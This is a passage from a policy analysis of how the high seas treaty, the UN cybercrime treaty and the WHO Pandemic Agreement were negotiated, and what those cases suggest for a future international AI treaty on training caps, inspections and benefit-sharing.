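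| Protected areas | The European Union, Australia, New Zealand and other developed countries | New reserves by a three-quarters vote | A right to object, and deference to existing fishing, shipping and mining bodies |
| Environmental impact assessments | The same developed countries, though small island states wanted stricter rules | Early screening of more projects, and published reports | Each state still decides on its own projects |
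| Capacity building and technology | Developing countries | A duty on parties to ensure capacity building | Technology transfer only on terms that both sides accept |

A package can succeed where separate treaties fail. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a treaty on marine reserves would leave rich countries 3 points better off and poor countries 1 point worse off, because the poor countries would have to administer rules that mostly served other people's priorities. A treaty on sharing benefits would leave poor countries 3 points better off and rich countries 1 point worse off. Each side would reject the treaty that left it worse off, so neither would pass. If one treaty did both things, each side would gain 2 points.

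### The groups and their interests

The Group of 77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, wanted rules giving its members a share in the genetic resources of the high seas. The African Group, most of whose members also belong to that bloc, was among the strongest supporters of treating these resources as the common heritage of humankind. Small island states in the Pacific and the Caribbean wanted a share too, but they also wanted strict environmental rules because damage just outside their waters can easily spread into them.

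The European Union had supported a new treaty since 2006. In February 2022 it launched the High Ambition Coalition, a group of governments that promised to finish the negotiations quickly and protect more of the ocean. Its members came from several regions and included Chile and Morocco.

Other states doubted that a new treaty was needed. According to Bodansky, the United States, Canada, Japan, Iceland and Russia argued until well into the process that existing agreements were adequate. They feared that a new one would limit the freedom of the high seas and weaken the regional organisations that manage fishing.

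These groups often split. China negotiated alongside the Group of 77 but generally sided with developed countries in wanting national control over research and environmental decisions, because it expected to be active on the high seas itself. The United States opposed sharing the benefits of genetic sequence data but worked with the Pacific islands, Canada, Australia and New Zealand to protect the traditional knowledge of Indigenous peoples. *Summary of the Resumed Fifth Session of the Intergovernmental Conference* (Kantai, Ovalle and colleagues, 2023) reports that governments also divided according to whether they had maritime disputes and whether they belonged to the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea. Governments that opposed each other on one article could be allies on the next, which probably made them more willing to compromise.

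### How the deal came together in March 2023

Delegates spent the first two sessions stating their views, because they had not yet authorised the conference president, Rena Lee of Singapore, to write a draft. She circulated one in 2019, and the talks became faster and more detailed. At the fifth session, in August 2022, she had small groups meet separately to settle particular articles.

That session still ended without a treaty. Governments had not agreed whether rich countries had to share money from genetic resources, when a project would need an environmental assessment, or how the conference of the parties would vote. Greenpeace's *Media Briefing* blames Canada, the European Union, Britain and the United States, which it says began to compromise on money only in the last 48 hours. Greenpeace was campaigning to pressure these governments before the next session, so its account is partisan.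 But the failure shows that a package is not enough if one side thinks the other is offering too little.

Two decisions under the UN biodiversity convention in December 2022 made the high seas treaty easier to conclude. Governments agreed to develop a system for sharing the benefits of genetic sequence data, and Bodansky thinks this settled that the treaty would cover such data too. They also set a target of protecting 30% of the Earth's surface by 2030. Because the high seas cover about half of that surface, governments that took the target seriously had a stronger reason to pay for a treaty that could create reserves there.

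The talks resumed on 20 February 2023 and ended with 36 hours of almost continuous negotiation behind closed doors. Some delegates flew home without knowing whether there would be a treaty. Early on Saturday 4 March, the remaining negotiators agreed on genetic resources and finance, Kantai and colleagues report. They then settled the articles that depended on that deal, and Lee announced the agreement that evening.

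This method had drawbacks. The closing meeting approved a text that delegates had discussed only in the closed talks, and the public did not see it until almost 24 hours later. Nicaragua complained that the process made it hard for smaller developing countries to take part. Russia said that unofficial deadlines had harmed the quality of the work.

*The ship has reached the shore* (Mendenhall, Tiller and Nyman, 2023) calls the outcome "somewhat surprising" and attributes it to several influences that affected one another. The package explains why a deal was possible, but not why governments reached it in March 2023 after failing seven months earlier.

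### What each side traded

Some developing countries first wanted to require researchers to get a permit before collecting genetic material on the high seas. Some developed countries wanted no rules on collecting at all. The treaty requires parties to publish details of each collecting voyage before and after it takes place, but does not require a permit. Researchers must also deposit samples and sequence data where others can use them.

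Payment was harder to agree on. Developing countries wanted royalties on products made from the material, while some rich countries rejected any compulsory payment. They compromised on a fixed charge. On top of its contribution to the treaty's regular budget, each developed country that joins must pay half that amount into a special fund. The conference of the parties may later replace this charge with another system, such as royalties.

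Rich countries accepted the charge partly because nobody knows what the genetic material is worth. Most research so far has used organisms from national waters, and Bodansky thinks commercial products from the high seas are a long way off. Developing countries exchanged a claim on uncertain future profits for a small but reliable income. The treaty requires recipients to spend the money on conserving and sustainably using marine life, so the payments also further the European Union's aims.

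Negotiators reached a similar compromise on environmental assessments. Pacific and Caribbean states wanted a full assessment of any activity likely to have more than a "minor or transitory" effect, the threshold used in Antarctica. The United States and others preferred the 1982 convention's much higher threshold of substantial pollution or significant harm. Under the treaty, an activity that may pass the lower threshold needs a short screening, and it needs a full assessment only if it may pass the higher one.

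Many developing countries also wanted an international body to have a say in whether a project could go ahead. Russia and most developed countries insisted that this was a national decision, and they won. Negotiators settled this question together with the right of other parties to raise concerns.

The part on capacity building was the least contested, since nearly everyone agreed that developing countries needed help to carry out the treaty. The main dispute was over the terms for transferring technology. Developing countries wanted "fair and most favourable terms", while the United States and other developed countries wanted the two sides in each transfer to agree on the terms. The treaty includes both conditions, and in practice the second allows a supplier to refuse.

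### Common heritage and freedom of the seas

The hardest argument was over two competing principles. Under the 1982 convention, the minerals of the deep seabed are the **common heritage** of humankind. An international authority regulates mining there, and every country is entitled to share the benefits. Under the **freedom of the high seas**, ships from any country may sail, fish and do research in international waters.

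Neither principle clearly covered genetic material. Governments knew little about deep-sea life when they negotiated the convention in the 1960s and 1970s, as the political scientist Alice Vadrot explains in the European Research Council's *Who controls the science of the high seas?* Developing countries argued that genetic resources should be common heritage, like the minerals, while developed countries argued that researchers should be free to collect and use them.

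Researchers from Vadrot's team at the University of Vienna attended the sessions where this dispute took place, took notes on what delegates said and did, and entered them in a database. *Zooming In on Agreement-Making* (Vadrot, Langlet and colleagues, 2025) describes the database, which covers the whole negotiation from 2018 to June 2023, including positions, alliances and the length of statements. Researchers can use it to follow how an argument changed from one session to the next, which they cannot do from the final text.

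In *Who owns marine biodiversity?*, Vadrot, Langlet and Tessnow-von Wysocki (2021) used notes from the earlier sessions and found that developing countries invoked common heritage both as a legal argument and as a negotiating technique to challenge inequality between countries. A delegate who invoked the principle was also asking why a few rich states should have nearly all the ships, laboratories and patents.

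*Contested Waters* (Sander, 2025), a master's thesis that Vadrot supervised, extended the study to the later sessions. Sander sorted governments' statements by whether they supported or opposed common heritage and by the reasons they gave. She found that the principle entered the treaty but that its meaning narrowed during the negotiations. Her thesis uses the team's own data, so its agreement with the earlier study is not independent confirmation. Both studies probably record what governments said in the meeting rooms better than the trades their heads of delegation made in private at the end.

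Near the end of the talks, some delegations suggested keeping both the common heritage principle and the freedom of the high seas out of the preamble. The treaty's article on general principles lists the common heritage principle "which is set out in the Convention" and the freedom of marine scientific research, "together with other freedoms of the high seas", without any explanation of how the two relate.

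The words "which is set out in the Convention" help to show how the meaning of the common heritage principle narrowed. Developed countries can say that the 1982 convention applies the principle only to seabed minerals, so the new treaty does not extend it to genes. Developing countries can answer that a treaty on marine life would have no reason to mention the principle if it covered only minerals. Because the text allows both readings, each government could tell its parliament that its own principle had survived.

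Leaving the principle ambiguous worked because the negotiators wrote separate rules on notification, data and payments, which parties can follow without deciding who is right about the principle. Ambiguity would be more dangerous in an AI treaty without such rules. For example, the United States and China could both accept that AI must remain "under human control" and still disagree about whether a particular training run was allowed.

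### How parties can create protected areas by vote

Under the treaty, parties first try to agree on a new marine reserve by consensus. If they fail, the conference of the parties can decide by a two-thirds majority that it has exhausted every effort to reach consensus, and then create the reserve with the votes of three-quarters of the parties present and voting. If 100 parties voted, 67 would have to agree to end the search for consensus and 75 would have to support the reserve, so one or two opponents could not block it but 26 could.

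The decision becomes binding 120 days after the meeting on all parties except those that object in time. Japan first proposed this right to object, which Bodansky describes as a concession made in return for allowing a vote. IDDRI says negotiators included it "reluctantly".

A party may object only on the ground that the decision conflicts with the treaty or with the party's rights under the law of the sea, that it unjustifiably discriminates against the party, or that the party cannot practicably comply. The party must explain its reasons in writing, adopt measures with an equivalent effect as far as practicable, and report on what it has done. The objection lapses after three years unless the party renews it.

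A country might therefore keep fishing in a reserve closed to fishing, if it could show it was protecting the area in another way. Eco-Business' *Battering of global cooperation clouds future of high seas treaty* notes that nobody yet knows how this would work in practice. Experts told Dialogue Earth, which first published the article, that creating the first reserve could easily take three years.

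Such an exemption does limited damage at sea, because one country's boats may harm part of a reserve while other countries keep protecting it. It would do far more damage in a treaty that capped AI training. If the United States or China objected to the cap, its companies would have three years to build the systems the treaty was meant to prevent. A right to object would be safer in rules on things like the format of test reports, which would still serve their purpose if one country refused to follow them.

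### What happened under consensus in the Antarctic

The record of the Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources shows why supporters of the high seas treaty wanted to allow decisions by vote. The commission regulates fishing in the Southern Ocean and can create reserves there, but only by consensus among its 27 members.

The commission has created two very large reserves. Governments agreed on the more recent one, in the Ross Sea, in 2016 after a compromise that included an expiry date 35 years after it took effect. Since then, Russia and China have repeatedly objected to plans that the other 25 members supported, and by March 2026 the commission had created no more reserves. Those 25 supporters made up 93% of the 27 members, so the plans would easily have passed under the high seas treaty's three-quarters rule.

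The Ross Sea reserve shows that states can sometimes act even when decisions require consensus. Russia and China both accepted the reserve once the terms suited them. But either country could wait for better terms without losing anything, because the other members could not proceed without its agreement.

The high seas treaty cannot solve the Antarctic problem by itself. Its conference must respect the powers of existing bodies, and can only recommend measures where one of them already regulates an activity. Parties could not, for example, vote to overrule the Antarctic commission on fishing. The same applies to the 17 regional organisations that manage fisheries elsewhere, most of which decide by consensus, according to Eco-Business. A three-quarters majority may create a reserve and then have to persuade a fisheries body to stop the fishing there, even though a single member of that body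 can object.

States with large fishing interests had insisted on this deference, so it helped to secure the treaty but undermined one of its main purposes. An AI treaty would probably face similar demands, because standards bodies, export control groups and national AI institutes already exist and would want to keep their powers. None of these bodies can yet order a developer in another country to stop training a model. If governments were willing to create that power, negotiators could give it to a new body without taking it from an existing one.

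### Where the major powers ended up

China, the United States and Russia all won concessions in the negotiations, but only China has joined.

Tiller and Mendenhall (2023) report in *And so it begins* that China wanted the treaty to take effect only after 90 ratifications, arguing that it dealt with areas that belong to no country, but the others settled on 60. The treaty had 83 parties in January 2026, so it would not yet have been in force under China's proposal. But China did keep national control over environmental assessments. The treaty also states in several places that nobody may use it to support or reject a territorial claim, which matters to China because of its disputes in the South China Sea.

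China ratified the treaty in December 2025 and then became a candidate to host its secretariat, the permanent staff that organises meetings and handles information for the parties. Belgium and Chile had already offered by 2023, and Eco-Business' *Behind the race to host the high seas treaty* describes a contest between the three. The conference of the parties is due to choose the host at its first meeting in January 2027.

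The host gains prestige, jobs and visibility, though not control of the treaty. Location can also affect who attends. Tiller and Mendenhall give the example of the International Seabed Authority, which governments put in Jamaica partly as a symbol of developing countries' claims. Traveling there cost more than traveling to the cities where other international bodies met, and fewer states sent delegates. A government that wants influence over the high seas treaty therefore has a practical reason to bid to host. China can campaign for votes among the parties, while the United States has no vote.

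The United States signed the treaty but has not ratified it. US negotiators had obtained the high threshold for full environmental assessments, protection for scientific research, and technology transfer on agreed terms. Other governments wanted these provisions too, so the concessions did not benefit only the United States. But they will remain in the text even if the Senate never approves the treaty.

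Russia also got much of what it had asked for, including national decision-making on environmental assessments and deference to fisheries bodies. But at the adoption meeting in June 2023, its delegate called the treaty "not acceptable" and said Russia was not considering joining. He said Russia had refrained from calling for a vote out of respect for developing countries that believed the treaty would serve their interests. Delegates then argued for more than two hours about how to record Russia's position before putting it in a footnote.

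The package therefore did more to unite rich and poor countries than to bring in the great powers. The treaty can do without Russia and the United States for now, because 100 parties can protect parts of the sea by restricting their own ships. Negotiators of an AI treaty would have less room to make concessions to a government that might never ratify. They could reduce that risk by having certain limits take effect only once named states have joined, although any of those states could then delay the limits by staying out.

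### What an AI package could trade

An AI package could build on a similar division of interests. Many countries without frontier AI companies want computing power, access to good models, trained staff and some of the revenue. Governments that fear extreme AI risks want limits on training, mandatory tests and inspections. Poorer countries might see a treaty with only safety rules as a way to keep them behind, but one that offered only technology would do little about the danger.

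In the high seas talks, the rich countries that paid for the deal got the marine reserves they wanted. A similar deal on AI would be harder because the United States and China would have to supply most of the technology and accept most of the restraint. An American government that did not want limits on AI would gain little from paying other countries to support those limits.

In return, those countries could open their markets to models that passed the treaty's tests, provide land and electricity for data centres, and promise not to host developers trying to avoid the rules. The Netherlands and Taiwan could offer reliable supplies of chipmaking machines and chips. These benefits might interest American and Chinese companies, but they are probably too small to persuade either government to give up a lead over the other.

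The United States and China would need a trade of their own. The United States could, for instance, sell China more advanced chips if China let inspectors check how its large data centres used them. American companies would have to accept the same inspections. Each government would get evidence about the other's most advanced projects, which is hard to obtain now. But the United States currently treats its lead in chips as protection against China, so it would have to value the inspections more than the lead.

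Access to AI can also increase the risk that a treaty is meant to reduce. A country that received thousands of advanced chips, or the weights of a powerful model, could train a dangerous system or remove a model's safeguards, whereas a research ship supplied under the high seas treaty does not make a marine reserve harder to protect. Safer offers would include the use of models that stay on the developer's servers, tools for medicine and farming, and computing power in data centres that inspectors can visit. Poorer countries might object that a supplier could cut them off at any time, and would have good reason to ask for guarantees.

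Money might be easier to share safely. Developers could pay a fixed charge into a fund that trains safety testers in poorer countries and helps those countries respond to AI incidents. Like the high seas fund, it would serve both sides. But the bargaining would be harder because AI companies already earn large revenues and would know what a percentage would cost them, whereas the high seas negotiators were dividing profits that might never exist.

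The parties would also have to decide who delivers first. A government that receives chips can keep them if it later leaves the treaty, and one that has paused training cannot recover the lost time if its rival cheats. The parties could reduce both risks by trading in instalments, with a limited shipment of chips after each successful round of inspections.

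## What was put off until later, and what became of it

Negotiators can also reach agreement in stages, leaving the hardest questions until after adoption. Governments finished both UN treaties this way, while they still disagreed about important points. Whether they later settle such questions or repeat the argument in another forum depends partly on where the negotiators assigned them.

A treaty can name a subject and leave the details to the conference of the parties, which decides them at a later meeting, sometimes by vote. The decision can bind every party without another round of ratification, so a government that joins accepts some risk of being outvoted.

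Negotiators can also leave details to an annex, which is part of the treaty and normally binds all its parties. Until the annex is finished, governments cannot know everything they would be agreeing to.

A protocol is safer for governments that dislike the subject, because they can let the talks go ahead and then refuse to join the result. That option also means that the governments that want a protocol can expect less from it.

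The high seas treaty mostly leaves unsettled questions to its conference of the parties, and the cybercrime treaty leaves them to a possible protocol. Governments adopted the World Health Organization's Pandemic Agreement in 2025, but it depends on an annex that they still have not finished.

### What the high seas treaty left to its conference

The high seas treaty leaves a good deal to the conference that opens on 11 January 2027, but in most cases it also provides a temporary arrangement:

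| Matter left open | What applies until the conference decides | If consensus fails |
|---|---|---|
| Payments for genetic resources | Developed parties pay a fixed charge | Three-quarters vote |
| Rules of procedure | The rules of the negotiating conference | No vote; the old rules continue |
| Location of the secretariat | The UN's ocean law office does the work | Two-thirds vote |
| Fundraising target for the special fund, up to 2030 | No target | Two-thirds vote |
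| Working methods of the scientific body and the compliance committee | Neither body can start work | Two-thirds vote |

The payments were the most valuable matter put off until later. The fixed charge is half of a developed party's contribution to the regular budget. The treaty lists possible replacements, including a share of product sales, payments when a product reaches a certain stage of development, and a fee that rises with a country's level of activity.

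Suppose the conference adopts a yearly budget of $10 million and asks one developed country for 5% of it. That country would pay $500,000 towards the budget and another $250,000 into the special fund. Nobody can calculate the real amounts yet because the conference has not adopted its first budget.

The temporary charge could last a long time. If 100 parties voted on royalties, 26 could block them, and rich countries may well have that many votes. Even if they lost, each could delay the new system for up to four years and keep paying the temporary charge. Developing countries may therefore never get royalties, but they will still benefit from the temporary charge while they argue for them.

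One party cannot hold up all the conference's work by blocking its rules of procedure. The conference must adopt those rules by consensus, but until it does, the negotiating conference's rules apply, and they already allow decisions by a two-thirds vote. When it ratified the treaty, China stressed the duty to seek consensus, but it could not get rid of voting just by refusing to agree to new rules.

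### What the preparatory sessions could settle

The General Assembly set up a Preparatory Commission in 2024 so that the first conference would have drafts to work from. It met three times in New York, in April 2025, August 2025 and March–April 2026. Delegates worked on the treaty's institutions, its system for exchanging information, and its financial rules. Governments that had not ratified the treaty could take part in drafting.

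The commission could only make recommendations, so the parties still have to adopt even the drafts that delegates agreed on, and any party can reopen them.

Money and institutions remain among the main subjects for January. In August 2026, campaigners were still preparing briefings on finance, the secretariat and temporary arrangements, according to the High Seas Alliance's *Resources Archive*. The alliance has also drafted a template for proposing protected areas, since the treaty leaves some detailed requirements for proposals to its scientific body and the conference.

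Competition to host the secretariat has intensified as the conference approaches. The candidate cities are Brussels, Valparaíso and Xiamen, where China has already prepared a high-rise building, according to Global Times' *China’s Xiamen joins the bid to host High Seas Treaty secretariat* (2026). Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper and supports Xiamen's bid, but the building shows how much China wants to win.

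The treaty can survive the dispute over which city will host its secretariat. If the parties could not choose one in January, UN staff would continue to do the secretariat's work. A long dispute over the scientific body would do more damage, because that body has to assess proposals for protected areas before the conference can act on them.

### How disputed crimes became a possible protocol

The cybercrime negotiators dealt with Russia's long list of extra crimes partly by referring to other treaties. Under Article 4, a state that has joined another UN treaty must also outlaw that treaty's crimes when they are committed through a computer, as CADE's *UN approves its first comprehensive convention on cybercrime* describes. A party to the UN drug treaties, for example, must outlaw online drug trafficking. Article 4 does not cover "extremism", which Russia wanted included, because no UN treaty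 sets out an agreed crime of extremism.

Russia wanted the rest of the crimes on its list in the treaty itself. In August 2024 its delegation told the committee that the only alternative was a protocol, which the General Assembly would have to promise in a resolution. It also complained that Western delegations had suggested a protocol for these crimes early in the talks and were now reluctant to commit to one. The complaint is self-interested, but postponement does let a government offer to discuss something later to get it out of the current text, and then lose interest once that text is settled.

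Other governments worried about starting too soon. In Digital Watch's record of the 2024 negotiations, one delegation called a protocol premature but supported a proposal by Fiji, Colombia and others for talks on it to begin no earlier than two years later. The Global Initiative against Transnational Organized Crime, a research group, also warned before the final session that a protocol could broaden the treaty prematurely and lead to human rights abuses.

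The deal included a plan to negotiate a protocol later. The United Nations' *Draft resolution for consideration by the General Assembly* (2024) gave the committee two ten-day sessions for this, about a quarter of the time negotiators spent in formal sessions on the main treaty. The first was to take place two years after the treaty's adoption. The protocol was to address "additional criminal offences as appropriate", so Russia can say that governments promised to discuss its list, while its opponents can say that nothing on the list is appropriate.

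The treaty itself sets further conditions:

- At least 60 states must be parties to the treaty before the conference of the parties can consider a protocol for adoption.
- The conference must try to reach consensus. If it cannot, adoption requires two-thirds of the parties present and voting.
- A state must be a party to the treaty before it can join the protocol.

The treaty has three ratifications so far. It needs 40 to take effect and 60 before its conference could adopt a protocol. If exactly 60 parties then voted, 40 would have to support the text, so 21 could block it. Russia, which asked for the protocol, has not ratified the treaty and would currently have no vote on it.

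These conditions also give Russia's opponents a reason to ratify. Only parties can vote on a protocol, so if most Western countries stayed out, Russia could more easily assemble a two-thirds majority. A government that dislikes a protocol can refuse to join it, but it would still have to deal with countries that had accepted broader police powers.

### What governments proposed in 2026

The committee's secretariat asked governments in 2026 what a protocol should contain. Russia sent a complete draft in June and China sent proposals in August. The European Union, Britain, Norway and New Zealand replied in September, mostly with reasons for caution.

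| Government | Position on a protocol | Position on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Add terrorism, extremism, public disorder, trafficking, encouragement of suicide and other crimes, with wider police powers | Outlaw the criminal use of AI |
| China | Add terrorism, extortion, prohibited goods, online gambling and intellectual property offences | Outlaw deliberately spreading false information with AI |
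| European Union | Study the gaps first, then add only clearly defined crimes specific to computers | No separate AI crime without evidence of a gap |
| Britain | Show that neither the treaty nor any other agreement covers the problem | Same test as for any other crime |
| Norway | Add no crime unless technology materially changes its nature, scale or effect | Same test as for any other crime |
| United States | Decide whether a protocol is needed before discussing its contents | No proposal |

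Anjum and Abdalla report that Russia's draft also has a catch-all clause for other deliberate unlawful acts that cause substantial harm through computer systems. This closely resembles the approach its opponents rejected in February 2024. The draft would also extend electronic surveillance and undercover operations online. In November a Russian foreign ministry official said the protocol should also cover the "rehabilitation of Nazism", according to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI (2026).

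China's list is shorter, but one proposal could affect many companies. It could make firms that provide advertising, technical support or payment services liable if they "should have known" that criminals were using those services. Depending on the wording, technical support might include renting out access to an AI model.

The United States called the talks premature because the treaty is untested and not in force, according to Digital Watch's *UN Cybercrime Convention Protocol talks reveal competing visions*. Brazil, Nigeria and Ecuador broadly supported a protocol but wanted to limit it. Brazil warned against including crimes on which governments do not sufficiently agree, although it raised online violence against women and children as a problem. Countries like these three decided most disputes in the main talks, and the three gave Russia more support for holding negotiations than for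 its list.

The British and Norwegian tests are useful for judging the proposals on AI. Someone who uses an AI agent to break into a hospital's network already commits the treaty's crime of illegal access, which applies whatever technology is used. A separate AI crime would add nothing in that case. It could fill a gap if AI made possible a harmful act that existing law did not cover, but the government proposing it should be able to describe that act.

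None of these proposals would require a developer to test a model, limit its training or keep it under control. A protocol could therefore have a chapter on AI without regulating the most dangerous projects.

Postponing the dispute over these crimes let the committee finish the main treaty, but the two sides' positions have changed very little since 2024. Russia still wants a long list of crimes, and Western governments still want a short one.

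### Whether the protocol talks can begin in January

The committee is due to meet in Vienna from 18 to 29 January 2027. Sources differ on what it can do there, because governments have not finished the earlier task of writing rules of procedure for the conference of the parties.

The January 2026 session failed over the role of observers. At its end, the committee's Brazilian chair, Eduardo Paes Saboia, said the committee would have to "continue focusing on the draft rules of procedure", according to a United Nations transcript. He said the next chance to hold a ten-day session would be in January 2027. Ian Tennant, of the Global Initiative, concluded that discussions about protocols would have to wait until the rules were final.

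Later documents suggest that governments expect to discuss the protocol anyway. The Austrian Parliament's *Draft EU submission in view of the formal session* (2026) calls the January meeting a session "for a draft protocol" and mentions a paper from the chair on how to proceed. The Russian official told RAPSI that negotiations on the protocol would start then. Propp more cautiously describes a meeting to consider negotiating one.

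The 2024 draft resolution gave the committee both the protocol and the rules to work on, but did not require the rules to come first. UNODC lists them as separate parts of the committee's mandate. Global Network Initiative's *GNI Submission to the European Union’s call for evidence* (2026) notes that the European Commission has been preparing a common EU position on both.

The protocol talks can probably start in January without any legal obstacle, but they will have to share ten days of meetings with work on the unfinished rules. Governments that don't want a protocol could insist on finishing the rules first, and would then have little reason to finish them quickly. Russia could offer concessions on the rules to get the protocol talks moving, though it has not said it will.

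When governments put work off, they also rely on someone being willing to fund it later. Tennant reports that the UN could not pay for a full week of interpretation at the January 2026 session, and that Viet Nam covered the shortfall.

The missing rules have done limited harm so far because the cybercrime treaty is not in force. They will matter more once it has 40 ratifications, since its first conference must then meet within a year. Unlike the high seas treaty, the cybercrime treaty does not specify which rules the conference should use if governments still disagree.

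### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

The World Health Assembly, where the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) meet, adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, according to WHO. The agreement covers matters such as disease prevention, medical supplies and research. Its most disputed part is a system called Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS).

Under this system, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of pathogens that might cause a pandemic, and participating manufacturers would share the vaccines, tests and medicines developed with them. According to the main text, these manufacturers should aim to make 20% of their production available to WHO during a pandemic emergency, and must donate at least 10%. Governments left the conditions for sharing pathogens, the manufacturers' contracts and much of the rest to an annex.

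WHO member states planned to finish the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) by May 2026 but failed. In June, WHO's *Open letter to leaders of G7, G20, BRICS and all nations* (2026) said that "the world must finish what it started". In November, the member states again promised to finish the annex, this time for the World Health Assembly of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

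The delay holds up the whole agreement because no state can sign it until the Assembly adopts the annex. The agreement then needs 60 ratifications to take effect. Its rules on prevention and medical supplies are therefore delayed too, even though governments settled them in 2025.

Without this condition, rich countries could have ratified the rest of the agreement and lost interest in sharing vaccines, and developing countries could have ratified it and then refused to share pathogens. Each side can now be sure that the other will not get the agreement without the annex, but both lose the agreement if they cannot finish the annex.

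### Why the annex has been so hard to finish

Governments still disagreed in September 2026 about what the system would cover. Delegates had begun to agree that the annex should use both a list of known pathogens and criteria for identifying new ones, but they had not discussed the provisions for either, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026). Ramakrishnan wrote for the Third World Network, an advocacy group that supports developing countries' demands.

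Countries were also arguing over whether the definition should say "including" or "comprised of" these pathogens. "Including" would leave room for others, which most developed countries wanted. Many developing countries preferred "comprised of" because they wanted to know exactly what they would have to share.

Governments find it even harder to agree on when the duty to share should begin. Suppose scientists find a new virus in bats in a remote cave, and no person has caught it. Many developed countries want the country's government to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen with pandemic potential, and to supply samples and sequences on request. Many other governments say they should assess the risk first, because such a virus may pose no immediate danger to people.

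Suppose the virus then causes a serious outbreak that is not yet a pandemic. The country that shared the samples wants guaranteed access to any vaccine at that stage. Some developed countries want the samples but do not want to promise medical products before a pandemic emergency. A delegate from a developing country told the Third World Network that without contracts and early benefits, "we will not be able to take obligations" to share.

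Neither side of this trade is settled. Countries cannot decide how quickly to share pathogens until they know what they will receive, and companies' home governments cannot decide what to promise until they know how much access they will get. Negotiators left both questions to the annex, which moved the central bargain out of the main talks but did not make any part of it easier to resolve.

Delay also means losing experienced people. Anne-Claire Amprou, a French diplomat who co-chaired the original talks, warned that long negotiations lose the diplomats and health experts who were there at the beginning, according to Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026). This hurts small delegations most. Lia Tadesse Gebremedhin, a former Ethiopian health minister, said African countries might have only one or two negotiators when some others had 20 to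 25.

Amprou returned in November to help lead the annex talks (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). Her return restores some of the lost experience, but most delegations cannot count on getting their former negotiators back.

Amprou defends the original compromise, saying that a less ambitious text is better than nothing because governments "can build on that". This is a good argument for a treaty that can take effect, but a weaker one for the Pandemic Agreement, which nobody can sign yet. Still, the adopted text saves governments from renegotiating everything.

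### When postponement helps

All these postponements helped governments adopt a text, but none has yet settled the dispute that governments put off:

| Postponed matter | Where negotiators left it | What applies in the meantime | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High seas payments | Conference of the parties | A fixed charge on developed parties | First conference opens in January |
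| Extra cybercrimes | Possible protocol | The treaty's shorter list, once it is in force | First formal session due in January |
| Cybercrime rules of procedure | Ad hoc committee, then the conference | No agreed rules | No agreement in January 2026 |
| Pathogens and their benefits | Annex | No sharing system, and no signatures | Missed May 2026; now due in May 2027 |

Postponement can't fairly be blamed for all of this, because negotiators usually put off the questions they disagree on most. Those questions would probably have been hard to settle at any time, and if negotiators had not left them open, there might have been no treaty.

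Still, the high seas treaty is in a better position than the Pandemic Agreement, partly because its parties can create marine reserves, assess projects and pay into the special fund without ever agreeing on royalties. While governments keep arguing over the Pandemic Agreement, its members cannot carry out even the parts they accept.

The temporary rule also affects how hard each side will try to reach a permanent one. Western governments can accept the cybercrime treaty's short list of crimes indefinitely, so they have little reason to make concessions to Russia. Rich countries may also be content with the high seas charge. A postponed question is more likely to stay open if one side is content with the temporary rule, so the other side should consider whether it could accept that rule permanently.

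A deadline does not solve this problem by itself. Governments missed their deadlines for both the pandemic annex and the cybercrime rules. A vote can end a deadlock, but only if the governments that lose still comply. They are fairly likely to comply with a decision about which city hosts the secretariat, and much less likely to comply if it imposes an expensive duty.

### What an AI treaty could leave until later

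Negotiators could safely leave many of an AI treaty's institutional questions until later. The parties could choose the location of the secretariat, appoint a scientific panel and settle the format of safety reports after the treaty took effect. Existing UN staff could do the administrative work at first, as they do for the high seas treaty.

The parties could also negotiate a longer-term funding system later if the treaty included a temporary charge in the meantime, like the one in the high seas treaty. Without the charge, poorer countries would have only a promise of funding, and the pandemic talks suggest that many of them would then refuse to accept duties of their own.

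A treaty would have to include the limit on dangerous AI from the start. If it said that the parties would agree on a training limit later, developers could continue as before. Companies and governments that opposed a limit would be content with that arrangement and would lose nothing by prolonging the talks.

Delay would also make the eventual limit less effective. Suppose negotiators agreed in principle on a cap of 10²⁴ operations but spent two years on an annex, as governments are doing with the Pandemic Agreement. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better methods cut the operations needed by two-thirds a year. If that continued, the cap would have to be about 10²³ after two years to prevent the same models, and about 4 × 10²¹ after five, roughly 250 times lower than the original. Many more developers could reach such a low number, so inspectors would have more places to check.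 By then, some companies might already have built the systems that the cap was meant to prevent.

Verification has to be in the treaty as well. Neither the United States nor China would want to stop a training run unless it could check that the other had stopped too. Neither would want to let inspectors into its data centres before it knew what they would be looking for. The limit and the inspections depend on each other, as pathogen sharing and vaccine access do in the WHO talks, so leaving either to an annex would probably delay both.

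The main text could leave some technical details for later and specify which data centres inspectors may visit, how much notice they must give, what records they may see and what happens if a government refuses. A technical body could later update the list of sites and the equipment inspectors use. If governments disagreed about an update, the existing version would remain in force.

Negotiators could treat the number in a training cap the same way, by agreeing that it falls by two-thirds every year unless the parties vote to change it. A cap of 10²⁴ operations would become about 3.3 × 10²³ after one year and 1.1 × 10²³ after two. Developers could no longer benefit from a deadlock, and the United States and China would have a reason to keep negotiating if the cap proved stricter than necessary.

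But governments would fight over this temporary rule as hard as over a permanent one. Unlike the high seas charge, a cap that tightened automatically could cost companies a great deal, and the United States or China might refuse to ratify it or withdraw once it became costly.

A less demanding first rule would be easier to accept. It could require developers to report large training runs and let inspectors confirm the reports while the parties negotiated a cap. This would give governments practice in checking one another and might build some trust. But it would not stop anyone from training a dangerous model, so it makes sense only if governments believe they have time before such a model appears.

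## What civil society and companies changed

The cybercrime treaty still lacks rules for its conference, mainly because governments disagree about which campaign groups, companies and academics may attend and what they may say there. Many such observers followed the negotiations on both UN treaties. In the high seas talks, most of them wanted a treaty and helped governments write one. In the cybercrime talks, rights groups, security researchers and technology companies mostly tried to narrow the text, and many eventually asked governments to reject it.

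It is hard to prove that any civil society group or company changed a treaty. Even if a clause matches a campaigner's request, some governments may have wanted it anyway. Researchers have asked delegates what influenced them, taken notes at the talks, and tracked phrases from one draft to the next. These methods can show how an idea reached the negotiators, but not what the text would have been without it.

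### How observers took part in the high seas talks

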